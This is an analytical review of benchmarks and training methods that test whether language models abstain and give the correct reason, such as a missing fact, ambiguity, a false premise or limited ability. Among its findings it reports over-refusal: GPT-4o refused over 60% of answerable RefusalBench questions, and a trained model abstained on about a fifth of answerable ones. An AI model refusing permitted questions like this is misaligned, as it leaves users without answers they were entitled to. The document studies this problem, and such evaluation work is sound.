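Suppose a test has 100 questions that call for abstention, 25 for each of four reasons: a missing fact, a false premise, an undecided future and unclear intent. One model replies "There isn't enough information to answer that" to 70 of them, so its abstention recall is 0.70. But that reply gives the right reason only when a fact is missing, which is true of at most 25 of the 70 questions. If the model abstains equally often on all four kinds, it gives the right reason for about 17. A vaguer disclaimer, such as "I can't give a definite answer", would give the right reason for none, because it doesn't state a reason.

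*Joint success* is the share of such questions on which a model both abstains and names the right reason:

joint success = abstention recall × share of abstentions with the right reason

The model with the stock disclaimer has a joint success of at most 0.70 × 0.36, or 0.25. Another model might abstain on 45 of 100 questions and explain 40 of them correctly, which gives it a recall of 0.45 and a joint success of 0.40. AbstentionBench would rank this second model far below the first, although the second model's responses are more useful. A user who learns which fact is missing can supply it, and a system that learns it lacks a document can search for one.

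### Abstentions without an explanation

*Abstain-R1* reports both rates on a test of about 2,900 questions, most of them from AbstentionBench. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the explanation after each "I don't know" matched a reference explanation. The table covers the unanswerable questions.

| Model | Abstained | Abstained and explained correctly | Share of abstentions explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
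| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 9.4% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 47.2% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 56.9% | 30.7% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 50.1% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 89% |

Qwen2.5 7B abstained on nearly half of the questions but almost never explained why correctly. When the researchers added five worked examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the model abstained about as often as before (45.9%) but gave the right explanation on 36.7% of the questions, or 80% of its abstentions. The corresponding shares were 75% for the 3B model and 91% for the 32B model. The small models could usually give the right reason once an example showed them that they should give one.

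The two DeepSeek scores may be somewhat too high. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference explanations, so its own explanations, and perhaps those of the closely related R1, were more likely to match them.

### Reasons that models overuse

Other tests avoid missing explanations by making the model choose a reason from a list. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents ConfuseBench, a set of 650 cases from five datasets. The model lacks a necessary document in 250 cases, the query is ambiguous in 250, and the problem is too hard for the model in 150. The model indicates the cause by choosing to search for documents, ask the user, or reason step by step.

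| Model | Correct cause | Cases attributed to an ambiguous query |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 93% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Liu, Peng and colleagues report for each cause. Because 38% of the queries were ambiguous, a model that always asked the user for clarification would be right that often. Llama 3 70B almost always asked. When the cause was a model's own limited ability, the models recognized it only 2% to 20% of the time.

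The accuracies in the table may be too high. The reported recall for the three causes implies accuracies of only 40% to 46%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the only document supplied covers classes in London. A model may ask whether the user means London, even though the query is clear and the document is the problem. Asking the user is a fairly safe choice when a model is unsure of the cause, so some of the preference for it may reflect caution rather than misdiagnosis.

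Models favor a different reason when given a different list. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had over 30 models answer questions from supplied passages or refuse with one of six codes, which covered ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction. The researchers created these faults by altering passages and questions that had been answerable. Their "refusal accuracy" measures how often a model both refuses and gives the right code.

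Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with a single passage, 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. With a single passage, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it chose the right category of reason only 54.1% of the time. It also refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

Models overused "missing information" as a reason. They gave it in 25% of responses in the single-passage test, although it was correct for only about one item in nine. They often chose it when the real problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. This overuse also makes them appear good at recognizing missing information, just as the stock disclaimer is correct whenever facts are missing.

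### Faults in the question and limits of the model

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a simpler distinction. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions from six datasets, and a model must respond to each with an answer, "data uncertain" or "model uncertain". "Data uncertain" is right when the question has no definite answer, for example because a premise is missing. "Model uncertain" is right when the question has an answer that the model cannot find. The answerable questions are hard, consisting of olympiad mathematics problems and factual questions that normally require a search, which the models could not do.

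The score for "data uncertain" is an F1 that gives unanswerable questions and failed answerable ones equal weight. Let r be the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels "data uncertain", and let f be the share of failed answerable questions to which it gives the same label. The definition then simplifies to

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + f)

A model that labeled every question "data uncertain" would have r = f = 1 and would score 67% for that label and 0 for "model uncertain", an average of 33%.

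Several published scores are hardly better than this. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8% for "data uncertain", which Ren and colleagues call respectable, but only 4.0% for "model uncertain". On mathematics, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 68.1% for "data uncertain" and 0.0% for "model uncertain". GPT-4o had the highest average on factual questions, at 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest on mathematics, at 84.4%. Gemini 3 Flash answered far more questions correctly than either model but averaged only 50.5% on factual questions and 64.1% on mathematics.

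A weakness of the "model uncertain" score is that it does not penalize a model for giving this label to a question it could have answered. Ren and colleagues count the question as failed and the label as correct, which lowers only the accuracy score. The two scores therefore need to be read together.

Ren and colleagues read the responses and found that models confused flaws in the question with their own limitations, in both directions. In one problem, Marissa makes three quarters as much chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and the task is to find their combined output without being given either rate. Some models introduced symbols for the unknown rates and then attributed the failure to their own inability to solve for them. Another question was which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. Models that could not answer often called this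 question vague, although it is clear.

### Ambiguity when the prompt asks about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether ten models recognize ambiguity and whether they mention it when answering. They took 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. In one experiment the models judged whether each question was ambiguous, and in another they answered it. The table shows results for seven of the models without retrieved documents.

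| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
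| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous without showing it. The last column supports the claim that they don't show it, but the models were prompted to answer directly, which discourages follow-up questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when they were given retrieved documents.

The evidence that models recognize ambiguity is weaker. Qwen2.5 14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with gaps of about 24 percentage points. Some "clear" questions may have a second meaning that the annotators missed, but most of the false positives probably reflect a general tendency to call questions ambiguous.

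Su and Cardie also compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people named. When most models correctly judged a question ambiguous, they were more likely than people to say that a name could refer to several people or things, as in "Who is Ben Stone?". They were less likely to mention scope, as in a question about where fighting took place in the First World War, which could mean a continent or a single battle. Su and Cardie compared overall frequencies, so their results do not show how often a model named the right kind of ambiguity for a particular question.

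### Effects of size, tuning and reasoning

Larger models are usually better at giving the right reason. In ConfuseBench, Qwen2.5 72B identified the cause correctly more often than the 7B model. The gap was 13 points in the published accuracies but only about 3 points in the accuracies implied by recall. On RefusalBench, joint success rose from 5.1% for the 1B version of OLMo 2 to 19.3% for the 32B version, and Llama 3.1 70B scored about three times as high as the 8B model. The older Qwen 1.5 series stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Su and Cardie's results fit this pattern if GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is larger than Claude 3.5 Haiku, as their names suggest.

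UA-Bench gives the clearest comparison because it tested three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. The table shows the average of the two F1 scores.

| Model | Factual, thinking off | Factual, thinking on | Mathematics, thinking off | Mathematics, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.3% | 35.1% | 36.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 69.0% | 64.5% | 48.9% |

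The 32B model scored highest in every column, by at least 15 points. The 1.7B model did about as well as one that always gives the same label.

Turning thinking on raised the average on factual questions by 3 to 11 points and lowered it on mathematics by 11 to 16. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained for strong reasoning treat every problem as solvable. But thinking also raised accuracy on the answerable mathematics problems, from 54% to 78% for the 8B model, so the problems it still failed were harder. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the models still reasoned with thinking off, but more briefly.

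Other evidence shows smaller effects from reasoning. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of thinking changed its RefusalBench score by less than one point. In the *Abstain-R1* results, DeepSeek-R1 abstained less often than DeepSeek-V3 but explained a slightly larger share of its abstentions correctly. Both were built from the same pretrained model, but their later training differed in more than reasoning.

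Ren and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on solvable mathematics problems only. Its "data uncertain" score fell from 68.6% to 21.4% on mathematics but hardly changed on factual questions. Since f must lie between 0 and 1, the formula implies that r, the share of incomplete problems given the right label, was at least 52% before training and at most 24% afterward. Joint success on mathematics therefore fell sharply, but the published figures do not show how much of the fall came from answering more often and how much from choosing the wrong label.

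The only controlled comparison for preference tuning comes from Muhamed and colleagues, who tested OLMo 2 after SFT and after DPO. DPO raised joint success at every size. The largest gain was 3.4-fold, at 7B, but the SFT version must have started below 6%. The models also had to reply with an exact code, so DPO may have helped partly by making them follow instructions better. OLMo 2 comes from the institute that developed Tülu 3, and its training data may likewise have included CoCoNot's examples of justified refusal.

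Refusal accuracy combines abstaining with naming the reason, so the OLMo result does not show that DPO improves explanations. A model would also double its score if it abstained twice as often and gave the right reason in the same share of those abstentions. None of these studies reports that share before and after preference tuning. Those figures would help settle whether preference tuning makes disclaimers uniform, for which there is only indirect evidence. No published study compares a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version on this measure, and no attribution test here includes a model newer than Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025.

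### Reasons that depend on the model

As with any knowledge gap, the right response to the question about Wikipedia's dragon page depends on the model. One model may have memorized the page's history and can answer. Another may need to search for a document. A third may have the document but be unable to work out which edit fell on a leap day, so it should pass the problem to a stronger model.

ConfuseBench's formal definitions show where this dependence arises. In them, x is the query, y the answer, d the necessary documents and c a clarification of the query. H measures how widely the possible answers are spread, θ is the model being tested, and θ* is an ideal model that can solve any problem given the necessary information.

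uncertainty from limited ability = H(y | x, d, c, θ)

uncertainty from missing documents = H(y | x, c, θ*)

uncertainty from ambiguity = H(y | x, d, θ*)

Only the first definition refers to the model being tested. The other two describe what would stop an ideal model that lacked the documents or the clarification. A real model may have memorized the missing document and not need to search for it. It may also know too little to recognize an ambiguity. For example, a model that knows only one of the films may not recognize that the question about *The Jungle Book* is ambiguous.

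Fixed labels therefore become less accurate as models change. Liu, Peng and colleagues labeled a case "limited ability" when a language model failed despite having the right documents, and they planned to exclude any case that the tested model could solve. But every accuracy in their main results corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 130, the full size of each dataset. They seem to have scored all the models on the same labels, so a strong model could lose points for not reporting a limitation it did not have.

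UA-Bench avoids this by assigning the "model uncertain" label only after a model has failed an answerable question. However, as with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, each model's score then covers a different set of questions. RefusalBench reduces the problem by placing the fault in the supplied text. Its single-passage questions were adapted from questions that all the leading models in the study could answer, but some of the originals may have been too hard for the smallest models.

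A model can also give an honest reason that differs from the one the grader expects. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, a model may reply that it is unsure who the author is. This accurately describes the model's limits, but a grader looking for "false premise" will mark it wrong. If each question has only one category label, this response gets the same score as one that falsely calls the question vague.

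### Inferring the reason from several responses

Sampling a model several times offers another way to find out why it is uncertain. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, had a model answer each question ten times and measured the disagreement by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ share × log₂(share)

The sum is over the different answers. The analysis covers questions with an entropy above 0.89. Ten responses split seven to three have an entropy of 0.88, just below the threshold, while a six-to-four split has an entropy of 0.97.

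A second model, usually o1-mini, then reads the ten responses and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. For example, when a model is asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some responses name Robert Borden and note that he left office in July. Others name Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. The responses agree on the facts and differ only in the interpretation of "in 1920", which suggests that the question is ambiguous.

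Nan and colleagues had no correct labels to check these diagnoses against, so they clarified each question, sampled ten new answers and measured how far the entropy fell. If the diagnoses are right, clarification should lower the entropy most for the questions labeled ambiguous.

| Dataset and model | Labeled ambiguous | Labeled both | Labeled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
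| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is as predicted in every row, but the differences are small. Clarification should do little for a real knowledge gap, yet it reduced entropy by 24% to 52% on questions labeled as knowledge gaps. Some of this reduction probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept those on which ten responses happened to disagree strongly, and a new sample of responses would tend to disagree less even without clarification. The labels seem to contain some information about the cause, but they are far from reliable.

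Nan and colleagues also had the second model name the missing knowledge, then added a passage about it from a web search. On difficult physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. Identifying a gap therefore helps most when the model can apply the information it is given. In a manual check of 40 questions, the model still got 23 wrong with the added passage, usually because of faulty logic or calculation.

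The main weakness of Nan and colleagues' method is that it only examines questions on which the responses disagree. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports an experiment with 539 matched sets of questions, each containing one version with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one that is impossible to answer without clarification. On the last version, five models nearly always settled on one reading without asking for clarification. Their answers were often consistent and scored lower on standard measures of uncertainty than wrong answers to clear questions. The method would therefore discard many such questions before looking for a cause.

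Questions with several valid answers cause the opposite error. Asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model may answer "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times. The entropy is 1, which is above the threshold, even though the question is clear and every response is correct. The second model might recognize this from the responses, but none of its three labels fits.

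### Training models to find the right reason

Liu, Peng and colleagues first tried to improve diagnosis without training. They had the model write a follow-up question about whatever confused it, then suggested an invented answer and asked for a different one. If the follow-up question is "Which city do you mean?" and the suggested answer is New York, the model can easily offer London, which indicates an ambiguous query. If the follow-up question is about a fact the model does not know, the model tends to repeat the suggested answer, which indicates a missing document. A follow-up question that only rephrases the original indicates limited ability.

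With this procedure, GPT-4o's published accuracy rose from 49% to 61%, although its recall figures imply a smaller rise, from 41% to 45%. It recognized 62% of the cases with missing documents, up from 19%, but only 36% of the ambiguous queries, down from 76%. Much of the change was a shift from favoring one reason to favoring another.

Their training method, InteractDPO, teaches a model to write better follow-up questions. Standard DPO uses fixed pairs of responses, but in InteractDPO the model writes a new follow-up question during training and sends it to a search system or to GPT-4o playing the user. The new question becomes the preferred response in the pair if the reply leads to a correct answer to the original query, and the rejected response if it doesn't.

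| Source of the follow-up question | Correct cause | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 54.3% | 70.6% |
| After SFT | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| After standard DPO | 58.5% | 74.2% |
| After online DPO, with pairs chosen by a model | 59.2% | 75.0% |
| After InteractDPO | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 76.0% |

With InteractDPO, the 7B model wrote follow-up questions about as well as GPT-4o. InteractDPO beat standard DPO by only about 14 cases out of 650, which could be chance. The experiment shows that preference pairs can reward a useful question rather than a stock phrase if the label depends on whether the question solved the user's problem. It does not show that the 7B model learned to identify causes, because GPT-4o decided the cause and wrote the final answer in every setup tested.

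Ren and colleagues instead rewarded the correct label directly. They trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 mathematics problems, some of which they rewrote to remove a condition or make them too hard. A model earned 1 point for a correct answer or label, earned 0 for saying an ordinary problem was beyond its ability, and lost 1 for any other mistake.

The average attribution score on mathematics rose from 45.9% to 61.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 33.0% to 63.5% for Qwen3-8B with thinking. Both models also improved on factual questions, by 7 and 15 points, although the training contained only mathematics. Accuracy on answerable questions did not fall. However, the "too hard" label suits only models of similar strength, so a stronger model would need harder problems.

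*Abstain-R1* rewards a model for explaining in its own words why a question cannot be answered. On an unanswerable problem, the model gets 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if its explanation matches the reference. It loses a point if it abstains on an answerable problem. The researchers started from Qwen2.5 3B and also trained versions without some of the steps.

| Training | Abstained | Abstained and explained correctly |
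|---|---|---|
| None beyond the Instruct model | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| SFT on explained abstentions only | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, with no reward for explanations | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both, with the reward for explanations | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Reinforcement learning without SFT produced responses close to the stock disclaimer, and only 13% of abstentions included a correct explanation. Most of the improvement came from the example responses used in SFT. After SFT, the reward for explanations raised the share of abstentions with the right reason only from 78% to 81%. The fully trained model also abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions, slightly more than the 18.8% before training.
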